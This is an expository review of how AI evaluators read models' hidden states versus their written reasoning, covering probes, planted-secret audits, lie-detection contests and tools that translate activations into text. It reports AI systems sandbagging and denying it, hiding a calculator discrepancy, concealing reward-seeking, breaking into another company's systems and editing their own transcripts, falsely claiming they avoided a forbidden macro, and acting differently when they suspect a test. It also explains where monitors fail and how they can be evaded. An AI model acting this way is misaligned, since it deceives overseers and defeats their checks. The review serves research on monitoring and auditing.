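| Film recommendations | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |
| Average of 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 52% | 77% |

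Reasoning helped most when the answer required a calculation. It made the film recommendations worse, perhaps because they don't require a chain of steps and the extra text interfered.

### The answer before and during writing

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer in models' hidden states as the models wrote. They compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from the original text predictor to versions trained to reason at length. At each stage, they used a probe to try to predict the right answer to a puzzle or maths problem from the last hidden state.

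The original model's internal states already contained some information about the answer before it wrote anything. On true-or-false maths questions, the probe was right 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the same probe on a model with random weights. Training raised the probe's accuracy before writing by at most 11 percentage points, but it raised the accuracy of written answers by up to 49 points. So most of what the models gained from training showed up only once they began to write.

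As the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy rose on the harder reasoning tasks and stayed roughly level on a test of factual accuracy. The model's internal state at the end of the question poorly predicted whether it would answer correctly, and its state after the reasoning was usually a much better predictor. The table gives the AUC for each state, using the probability the probe assigned to the right answer.

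| Task (hardest version) | Standard model, before | Standard model, after | Reasoning model, before | Reasoning model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of deduction (MuseD) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Maths | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The change could have come from the extra computation or from what the model wrote. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, repetitions of the question, or reasoning about an unrelated problem. None of these made the states more informative. When they gave the standard model another model's reasoning, its states became about as informative as the other model's. The content of the text evidently caused most of the change.

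That result also limits what a probe at the end of the reasoning can prove. If the model has already worked out the answer in the text, the probe may only be detecting that written answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes the same point about stated reasons, noting that a late probe's agreement with a model's explanation doesn't show that the reason existed before the model wrote it. To claim that the late state holds information beyond the text, researchers would have to show that the probe does better than a reader of the same text.

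Writing can also lower a probe's accuracy. On MuseD, the probe was almost perfect before the model wrote anything, and its accuracy then tended to fall, most sharply in the strong reasoning models. The near-perfect start calls for some caution, because the probe could solve part of the task without relying on anything the model had learned. On the multiple-choice version, the same probe scored up to 57% on a model with random weights, compared with 25% for always choosing the most common answer.

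### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

If the states formed during reasoning contain the solution, moving one into a run without reasoning should help the model answer correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested this by patching. The researchers saved the state at every written token and substituted each one for the last state of the direct prompt, at the same late layer. On average, 17% of Llama's reasoning states and 28% of Qwen's produced the right answer.

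Those shares are less impressive than they sound. The researchers patched every question, including those the models already answered correctly, and the models were right 46% and 52% of the time without any patch. Patching in a randomly chosen reasoning state therefore made them less accurate overall. Guessing also explains some of the successes, since Qwen's patches worked 46% of the time on yes-or-no tasks and only 22% of the time on the others. A patch can also succeed without carrying the answer. The patched model could write up to 400 tokens, so a state from the start of the reasoning might just get it to work step by step. Early states did succeed more often than late ones, which fits that explanation.

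The researchers got much better results by combining states. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had not, and turned the direct prompt's last state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, with about 19 written tokens per question instead of 200 or more. On one arithmetic problem, Llama had answered −40 directly and 80 after reasoning, but it gave the correct answer, 48, after its state was turned.

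But the researchers needed the right answers to separate the states that worked from those that didn't, so the direction partly encodes their own knowledge. A direction averaged over a whole task did no better than direct answering, even on the questions used to build it, and neither did a first attempt to predict each direction from the prompt. The experiment shows that a small change to one state can lead a model to the right answer, but not that the model already held that answer when the question ended.

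### When the states run ahead of the text

On easier questions, a model's states can settle on an answer long before its reasoning mentions one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They stopped the reasoning at various points and tried to predict the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong, in three ways:

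- a probe that takes a weighted average of the hidden states so far;
- forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and asks the same model to choose an option at once;
- a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text so far and names the answer it points to, or replies that it can't tell.

On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's text lagged somewhat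 behind the probe even on hard questions.

The researchers call the early text on easy questions "performative", meaning that it looks like deliberation but comes after the model is already confident of its answer. Not all of the text is empty, since passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in replies where the probe's reading also shifted a lot. The reader was also told not to solve the question itself, so its low early scores show that the text had not yet stated an answer, but they don't rule out that someone could have guessed it.

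The forced answers matter more to the wider dispute than the probe does, because they are outputs and did about as well as the probe without any training. An evaluator who can interrupt a model's reasoning and ask for an answer may therefore learn what the probe would have revealed. The kind of probe also mattered a great deal. Ordinary linear probes on a single token did little better than guessing, because no single position reliably holds the answer throughout a long text.

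A probe can also detect a candidate the model is only considering, which can be mistaken for its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* used puzzles with several possible answers, all of which Qwen3.5-4B might name while reasoning. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 97% of the time, while a probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time, little better than chance. The final-answer probe was also at chance sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, but was right 86% of the time one token before, so it was mostly detecting the word about to appear. The same research group found the reverse on MMLU questions with a reasoning model, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. That result agrees with Boppana and colleagues.

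In other cases the decision forms late, so being able to read a decision early on one task doesn't mean it can be read early on another. *Why2Speak* probed a model that could act or abstain, and found that its internal states predicted its decision no better than the input text did until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 up to that point and 0.976 at the end.

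### What a probe adds to reading the reasoning

A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the tokens it has written, so the hidden states contain no information, in Shannon's sense, beyond what is in the text. A probe can still be useful if it finds a mistake more easily than a reader would. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested this on hard maths problems with two Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026).

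The researchers' probe predicted whether completed reasoning had led to a wrong answer with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given eleven simple features of the text, such as its length and how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum meaningful difference the researchers had set in advance. Combining the probe with the text features worked better than using the text features alone.

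To find out why an answer was wrong, researchers restarted the model several times from each of several points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. A sign error halfway through, for example, might cut a high success rate to almost zero. They sorted the failures into three types: problems the model almost never solved even from the start, near misses that it could still have solved from every point tested, and failures where one step ruined a promising attempt.

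For the 8B model, the probe rated the answer as probably correct in 81% of the attempts ruined by one step, compared with 47% of near misses. A second probe, trained differently but applied to the same hidden states, ranked the two types in the opposite order. The order therefore depended as much on how the researchers had built the probe as on what the model had computed.

Finding the step that ruined an attempt was harder still. Such steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through, so a rule that always picks a late step is a reasonable baseline. In ten runs with the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step never beat this rule, though averaging five probes did under one of two training schemes. These results may understate what the states contain, because the labels came from only a few restarts per step and the researchers had often saved states from slightly too early in the text.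 Still, restarting the model and reading its answers gave more detail about these failures than any of the probes, but took much more computation.

### Less text to read

The most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of leading models and concludes that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

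凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way take about 6 minutes. These times measure how difficult the problems are for people, not how long the model computes. If the model needs intermediate results for such a problem, they exist only in its hidden states, so a reader of the text cannot check them.

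Researchers at OpenAI found a similar trend from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. They attribute it partly to greater ability, but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model reasoning at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so developers have a financial reason to prefer the stronger one.

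A recent design change lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before each token of their reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested open models that do something comparable by running their layers repeatedly for each token. When the researchers raised the number of repetitions from four to eight, the amount of written text stayed fairly stable on most tasks. The length of a model's written reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how much computation produced it.

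### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. Instead of choosing a token at each step, they feed the final hidden state back in as the next input, and they produce words only for the answer. This avoids reducing each step to a single token, but it leaves evaluators with no written steps to read.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined two such designs, Coconut and CODI, in small models that reason in six vectors. They first cut the reasoning short to see whether the answers changed. On two sets of logic questions, the answers almost never changed, even with no reasoning vectors. The models' good scores on these questions apparently came from their training, and any search process a researcher found in those vectors would have been one the models didn't need to answer them.

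The vectors did matter on school maths problems. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the task is to find her total time. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the unembedding matrix to each vector, as the logit lens does, the top-scoring tokens included 30, then 40, then 70. These are the minutes she spent on the crosswords, on the sudokus and in total.

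To check this at scale, they searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at each vector for every number in a known solution, appearing in a workable order. They found complete solutions for up to 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model. Finding the expected steps is not very surprising, since both designs learn from written solutions. A model trained only on final answers might work in a less readable way.

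They also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. It proposes a step that a vector might represent, changes the numbers in the problem and checks whether the vector's top-scoring tokens change to match. For instance, if Carmen had solved 4 crosswords, the 30 should become 40. The method produced a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which are the answers an evaluator would most want to explain.

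## Models that withhold: reading internals against asking questions

The models discussed so far were not trained to hide anything, so an evaluator who doubted an answer could reword the question, draw more samples or ask follow-up questions, and treat the replies as fair evidence of what the model knew. This no longer works once a model withholds what it knows, because whatever produced a false answer can also shape the answers to follow-up questions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it when asked.

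Hidden states look promising here because a model can act on a secret only by using it in its computation, so the secret should be present somewhere in those states even when the model denies it. To test this, researchers need secrets they already know. They usually plant one in a model through further training, train the model to deny it, and then give various tools to an auditor who doesn't know the secret.

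### Fifty-six models with something to hide

The largest test of this kind is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, for example, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

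The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Text | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Text | 58.0% |
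| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | Text | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor began, with a helper model | Text | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Hidden states | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied inputs for the auditor, and without it the same tools were no better than chat. Tools that used hidden states did best on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

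Much of text's apparent advantage depends on how the researchers planted the secret. Completing raw text succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when it completes raw text, so the tool may be recovering the training material. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

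The benchmark also measures how an auditor uses a tool, and the auditor can use much less than the tool makes available. On the model trained to cheat at coding problems by hard-coding the test cases, one white-box tool identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty hurt the audits because it often produced confessions to misconduct the models had no tendency towards, and the auditor followed these up.

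Internal evidence could help a great deal if used well. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. But the auditor found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two text tools.

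### A refusal may not involve the secret

Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor an easier job. They told it what kind of secret to look for, and it had to guess the details from one exchange, with or without help from an extra method. The table shows the results when the researchers asked each model directly about its secret.

| What the model hides | Best text methods | Methods using hidden states |
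|---|---|---|
| A word that it gives hints about but never says | Weak | Weak |
| An encoded instruction that it follows but won't reveal | Over 90% success | Better than the reply alone, but less successful |
| The user's gender, which shapes its advice | Over 90% success | Better than the reply alone, but less successful |

The best text methods had the model continue a partly written message, either its own or the user's. These methods did badly on the word game because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret English word. They did notably better when the researchers let the model give the word in another language.

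Hidden states gave weaker results because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the states behind the refusal may contain no trace of it. On ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to reply, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor significantly in most settings. The same readings from the original model, which had no secret, generally didn't help. An evaluator should therefore read the states while the model is doing something that depends on the hidden fact, and not only while it is denying that fact.

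In an earlier draft of the study, methods based on hidden states had looked far better at finding the secret word. The model in that draft had been trained on little except the word game, which biased its hidden states towards the secret. After the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, no method worked well when they asked about the word directly. A planted secret can evidently make internal tools look better than they are, just as AuditBench's documents probably did for a text tool.

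### What internals add to a reader of the text

A monitor has a narrower task than an auditor because it only has to judge whether a particular reply is dishonest. In July 2026, teams competed at this task in a contest called Aletheia's Quest, which had one track with access to the suspect model's internals and one text-only track. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, entered both. The suspect models had between 27 and 120 billion parameters, and the organisers had fine-tuned some of them to lie in particular styles. In the text-only track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect and consult a smaller trusted model.

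The table shows averages over three model families and two datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies.

| Detector | Track | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model judges the reply | Text only | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | Text only | 0.567 | 0.512 |
| Best of three basic probes | White-box | 0.644 | 0.538 |
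| EleutherAI's detector | Text only | 0.926 | 0.832 |
| EleutherAI's detector with internals | White-box | 0.945 | 0.890 |

Follow-up questions predicted the mistakes of honest models well, but they did little better than guessing on models that withhold what they know. Access to internals added 0.019 to the AUC of EleutherAI's detector, but it cut the balanced error rate (one minus balanced accuracy) by about a third. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from a better-placed cut-off.

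Even this gain comes only partly from hidden states. EleutherAI's main addition was to show the suspect its own conversation in a third-person audit, ask whether the final reply was honest, and compare the probabilities of "no" and "yes". This needs only grey-box access. A probe on the hidden states contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the trusted model had found no factual claims to check. The contest doesn't show how much hidden states add by themselves, but it suggests an upper limit for this design. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap between its two scores, which were about 0.97 and 0.95.

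EleutherAI also worked out why reading the text had been so effective. The researchers took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They paired all 120 with the same reply, a polite claim not to know the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 and true for the others, yet three trusted models could tell the two groups apart with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether one trusted model could answer the question itself worked better, with an AUC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so one model's knowledge is a good guide to another's.

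Fact-checking a suspect model with a trusted one works for trivia. It doesn't help when the suspect model hides its own goals, and it works less well when the suspect model knows things the trusted one doesn't. EleutherAI expects this method to become less effective as models become more capable.

Probes often did very well on the kind of lie they were trained on, but all five linear probes that EleutherAI tested later did significantly worse than guessing on at least one new dataset, giving lies lower deception scores than honest replies. An evaluator who relied on such a probe in an unfamiliar setting could confidently mistake lies for honest replies.

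### Translating hidden states into sentences

A probe can only detect what its trainer chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that instead describes a hidden state's contents in English. The tool needs no labelled examples of lies or secrets, so its descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for.

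The tool has two modules, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one hidden state, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the original vector. If h is the hidden state, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average hidden state, the score is

score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

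A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the tool does no better than if it always guessed the average state.

The copies can't do this at first, since they have never been given a hidden state in place of a word. The researchers took the hidden states at the ends of many text fragments and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each fragment. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the state and the reconstructor to produce the state from the summary. After this stage, the tools scored 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then trained the two together without summaries. The verbaliser received a higher reward the closer the reconstructed state was to the original, and the reconstructor learned to reduce the remaining error. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

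This training doesn't reward truth. In principle, the two modules could develop a private code that only looks like English. The researchers found little sign of one, because paraphrasing the passages, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

Invented detail is a bigger problem. Given a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, the tool's output mentioned a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But the researchers could test this only for claims about the text, because they had no way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

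The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so the concern that a probe may work out an answer rather than find it is much more serious here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things that the hidden state does not encode, so they treat its output as a source of hypotheses and look for other evidence.

In one case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it had already worked out 491 before it called the calculator. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate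 method, which traces how internal features influence an output, also showed that the model had computed the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the calculator.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. To change what it appeared to believe, the researchers edited the tool's description of one hidden state so that "reward" became "penalty", converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model along the difference between them. It then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered in a random direction. This is evidence that the model used the information, not just that a reader could find it there. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers repeated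 the test through Anthropic's public interface.

The tool also helped to find a planted motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, an auditing agent without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. It added nothing when they could search only the data from the first stage of training, where a plain text search almost immediately found the documents that had taught the model about the flaws.

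### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators usually check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and Claude models sometimes write that a scenario seems artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 didn't write down. In one simulation, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It could have used this to blackmail the engineer but declined to. It wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its hidden state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

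To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had the tool describe the state at each one. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to an evaluation in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

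The real conversations are an essential comparison because the any-of-50 rule magnifies small error rates. If the method wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The low rate in real use makes it unlikely that such errors explain a figure of 26%. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the method flagged two, and in both the user had been designing evaluations.

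Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the readings in the same direction on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

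This is good evidence that the tool responds to something connected with being tested. It is weaker evidence that the model suspects it is being watched, because one description that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without wondering whether anyone is watching. The tool can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the tool detected awareness, and the tool found no sign of it even in the tokens next to those remarks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

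The study also leaves open whether reading the internals was necessary. It compares the hidden states with what the model wrote, not with what it would have answered if asked whether this was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two good reasons to distrust such an answer. The model might work it out only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. But they didn't report asking, so we don't know how large the gap is between the hidden states and the best available output.

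Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did ask. The study gave 11 open models 400 texts, half from evaluations and half from deployment, and compared a probe with the models' own classifications. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Probe's AUC at its best layer | Accuracy when asked | Usable answers |
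|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the largest difference, but 40% of its replies contained neither of the accepted answer words, and Manek excluded those replies when calculating accuracy. A model that fails to follow the format this often may also answer unreliably when it does follow it, so the low score could partly reflect trouble with the instructions.

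More generally, the two columns are hard to compare because they use different measures. Manek recorded the words but not the margins, so a bias towards one answer, like that of the small model that always said YES, could explain some of the gap. For Gemma 2 2B, the answers were at least as informative as the probe. None of these models had any known reason to hide its judgment, and a gap alone isn't enough to distinguish concealment from an ordinary failure to answer.

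### Cheap probes for deception and cheating

Translating hidden states into text takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each state, so covering even one long transcript in full is impractical. A linear probe needs little enough compute to run on everything a model produces.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained such probes on simple examples. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another used short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, including hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

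Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still don't consider this a robust defence against deception. One difficulty arises when deception is rare. If 100 of a million replies were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Such a probe can help reviewers select replies to examine more closely, but it can't settle whether a model lied. EleutherAI also had probes that reversed on new data, which is another reason for caution.

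Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to cheating that nobody deliberately introduced. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, to include copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem independently.

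The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between averages over simple, artificial code examples. To learn what it represented, they searched for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general, rather than a quirk of code. But the passage only describes cheating, so strong activation doesn't by itself show that the model is cheating.

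Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning missed. This could matter when agents tamper with the written record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire, models involved in the incident tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

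### Who decides what the model was hiding?

All these comparisons need a way to establish what a model knew. In the lie-detection contest, the organisers asked each model the same question several times without any pressure to lie. If its answers agreed, they treated that answer as the model's belief and counted a later statement that contradicted it as a lie.

This works for a model that lies in some situations and answers honestly in others, but not for one that withholds the same fact every time, because then there is no honest answer to compare with. It also favors methods that read the model's text, since every lie in the test contradicts something the model has already revealed in its outputs. Access to internals should matter most for lies that only a look inside the model would expose, but EleutherAI doubts whether current methods can produce a reliable set of them.

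The definition can also count honest replies as lies. In one example, a model states that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer as an exercise, and then places the city in Luxembourg. This would mislead no reader, but it still counts as a lie. In long tasks, however, an agent can mislead its user by omission, without making any false claim that an evaluator could label.

Planted secrets avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know what they planted, but these secrets may not resemble ones that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internals. Concealment that develops over months of varied training might be more widely spread and harder to find. It could also be harder to draw out with text, since there might be no documents or example conversations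 for the model to reproduce. Nobody knows which of AuditBench's groups, if any, resembles a future model whose concealment was not planted, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing every tool on many kinds of model.

Natural cases provide some evidence, but they are hard to count. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros (short stored programs) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. Descriptions of its hidden states referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not. Investigators could recognise this case because the code contradicted the claim. Cases without such a contradiction would go unnoticed, so the known examples can't show how often concealment happens or how much of it either method misses.

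Even a reliable tool could lose its value if developers trained models to look harmless to it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, warns against rewarding models for this.

Anthropic is still investing more in internal monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the decline in written reasoning, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. The team does not yet trust tools that translate those states into text enough to use them as a primary line of defence.

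## How evaluations should measure and report a gap

Evaluators usually test a model to support or reject a claim about it. A company may claim that its medical chatbot answers well, that its new model can't help anyone make a weapon, or that its coding agent reports honestly on its own work. A gap between hidden states and outputs can undermine one of these claims and not affect another, so evaluators need to decide which claim they are testing before they measure anything.

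### What a gap means for each claim

A claim that a product answers well should rest on its outputs, because those are what users get. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and a probe on its hidden states is right 90% of the time, users still get a wrong answer 30% of the time. The gap may show the developer where to look for an improvement, but users benefit only if the answers improve, and that improvement may be small. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that ranked answers far better than any output score, yet using it to choose among a thousand samples raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

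The evaluator also has to score the right outputs. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Anthropic also advises against relying on refusal rates alone, because a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well while failing people in a crisis.

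A gap is direct evidence against a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer says that its model can't tell workable weapon designs from unworkable ones, and cites the model's 50% score when asked. If a probe separates the two on unfamiliar kinds of design, and no classifier can do so from the wording alone, the model has information that its answers don't reveal. Another prompt or a little more training might bring it out. This result doesn't show that the model could produce a design, which is much harder than telling two apart. But the evaluator should withhold approval until somebody has tried harder to get the answers from the model itself, including by training a copy of it.

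On Harding and Sharadin's account, the trained copy is a different model. That distinction matters less here because anyone who downloads a model can train it. The developer needs to show that people can't easily train the released model into a dangerous one.

A probe that finds nothing supports the developer's claim only weakly. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains, different probe readings show that two hidden states differ, but identical readings leave open whether the model distinguishes them. A linear probe ignores every change at right angles to its weights, so it misses most of the ways two states can differ.

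The value of a null result depends on how often the probe would have found the knowledge if it were there. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has it, and the probe gives a false alarm for 5% of models that don't. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

| How often the probe detects real knowledge | Suspicion after a positive result | Suspicion after a null result |
|---|---|---|
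| 60% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

A null result from the weaker probe only halves the suspicion. Evaluators need to estimate a probe's detection rate to know which row of the table applies. They can do this by testing the same kind of probe on facts the model demonstrably knows or on facts they have planted, although planted facts may be easier to find than natural ones.

A claim that a model is honest needs evidence from both its outputs and its hidden states. Outputs show what the model told the user, but a false statement may be an ordinary mistake. Hidden states may show what the model had worked out, but a probe for deception can also react to a story about a liar. Investigators needed both to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed the rigged calculator.

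Mahran derives that when an evaluator checks such sources against one another, an agent can use its reasoning to hide only what every other source misses, provided it can't alter those other sources. For example, a coding agent can write in its reasoning that it ran every test on a program, but if the claim is false, it will contradict a system log that lists each command. The log adds little protection if the agent can edit it.

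Adding a monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that the existing monitors can't. Two AI judges that detect the same things are no more useful than one. A probe with a modest AUC may therefore be more useful than a third judge if it catches lies that both judges miss.

### What tests of behaviour cannot distinguish

Mahran also explains why good behaviour in a test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The argument compares which inputs the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. If a grader can't distinguish a sound chemical procedure from one with a subtle flaw, a model that can is able to treat them alike without the grader noticing. But if the grader can tell them apart and the model can't, the model has to give both the same reply, and a test that requires different replies will reveal the model's inability.

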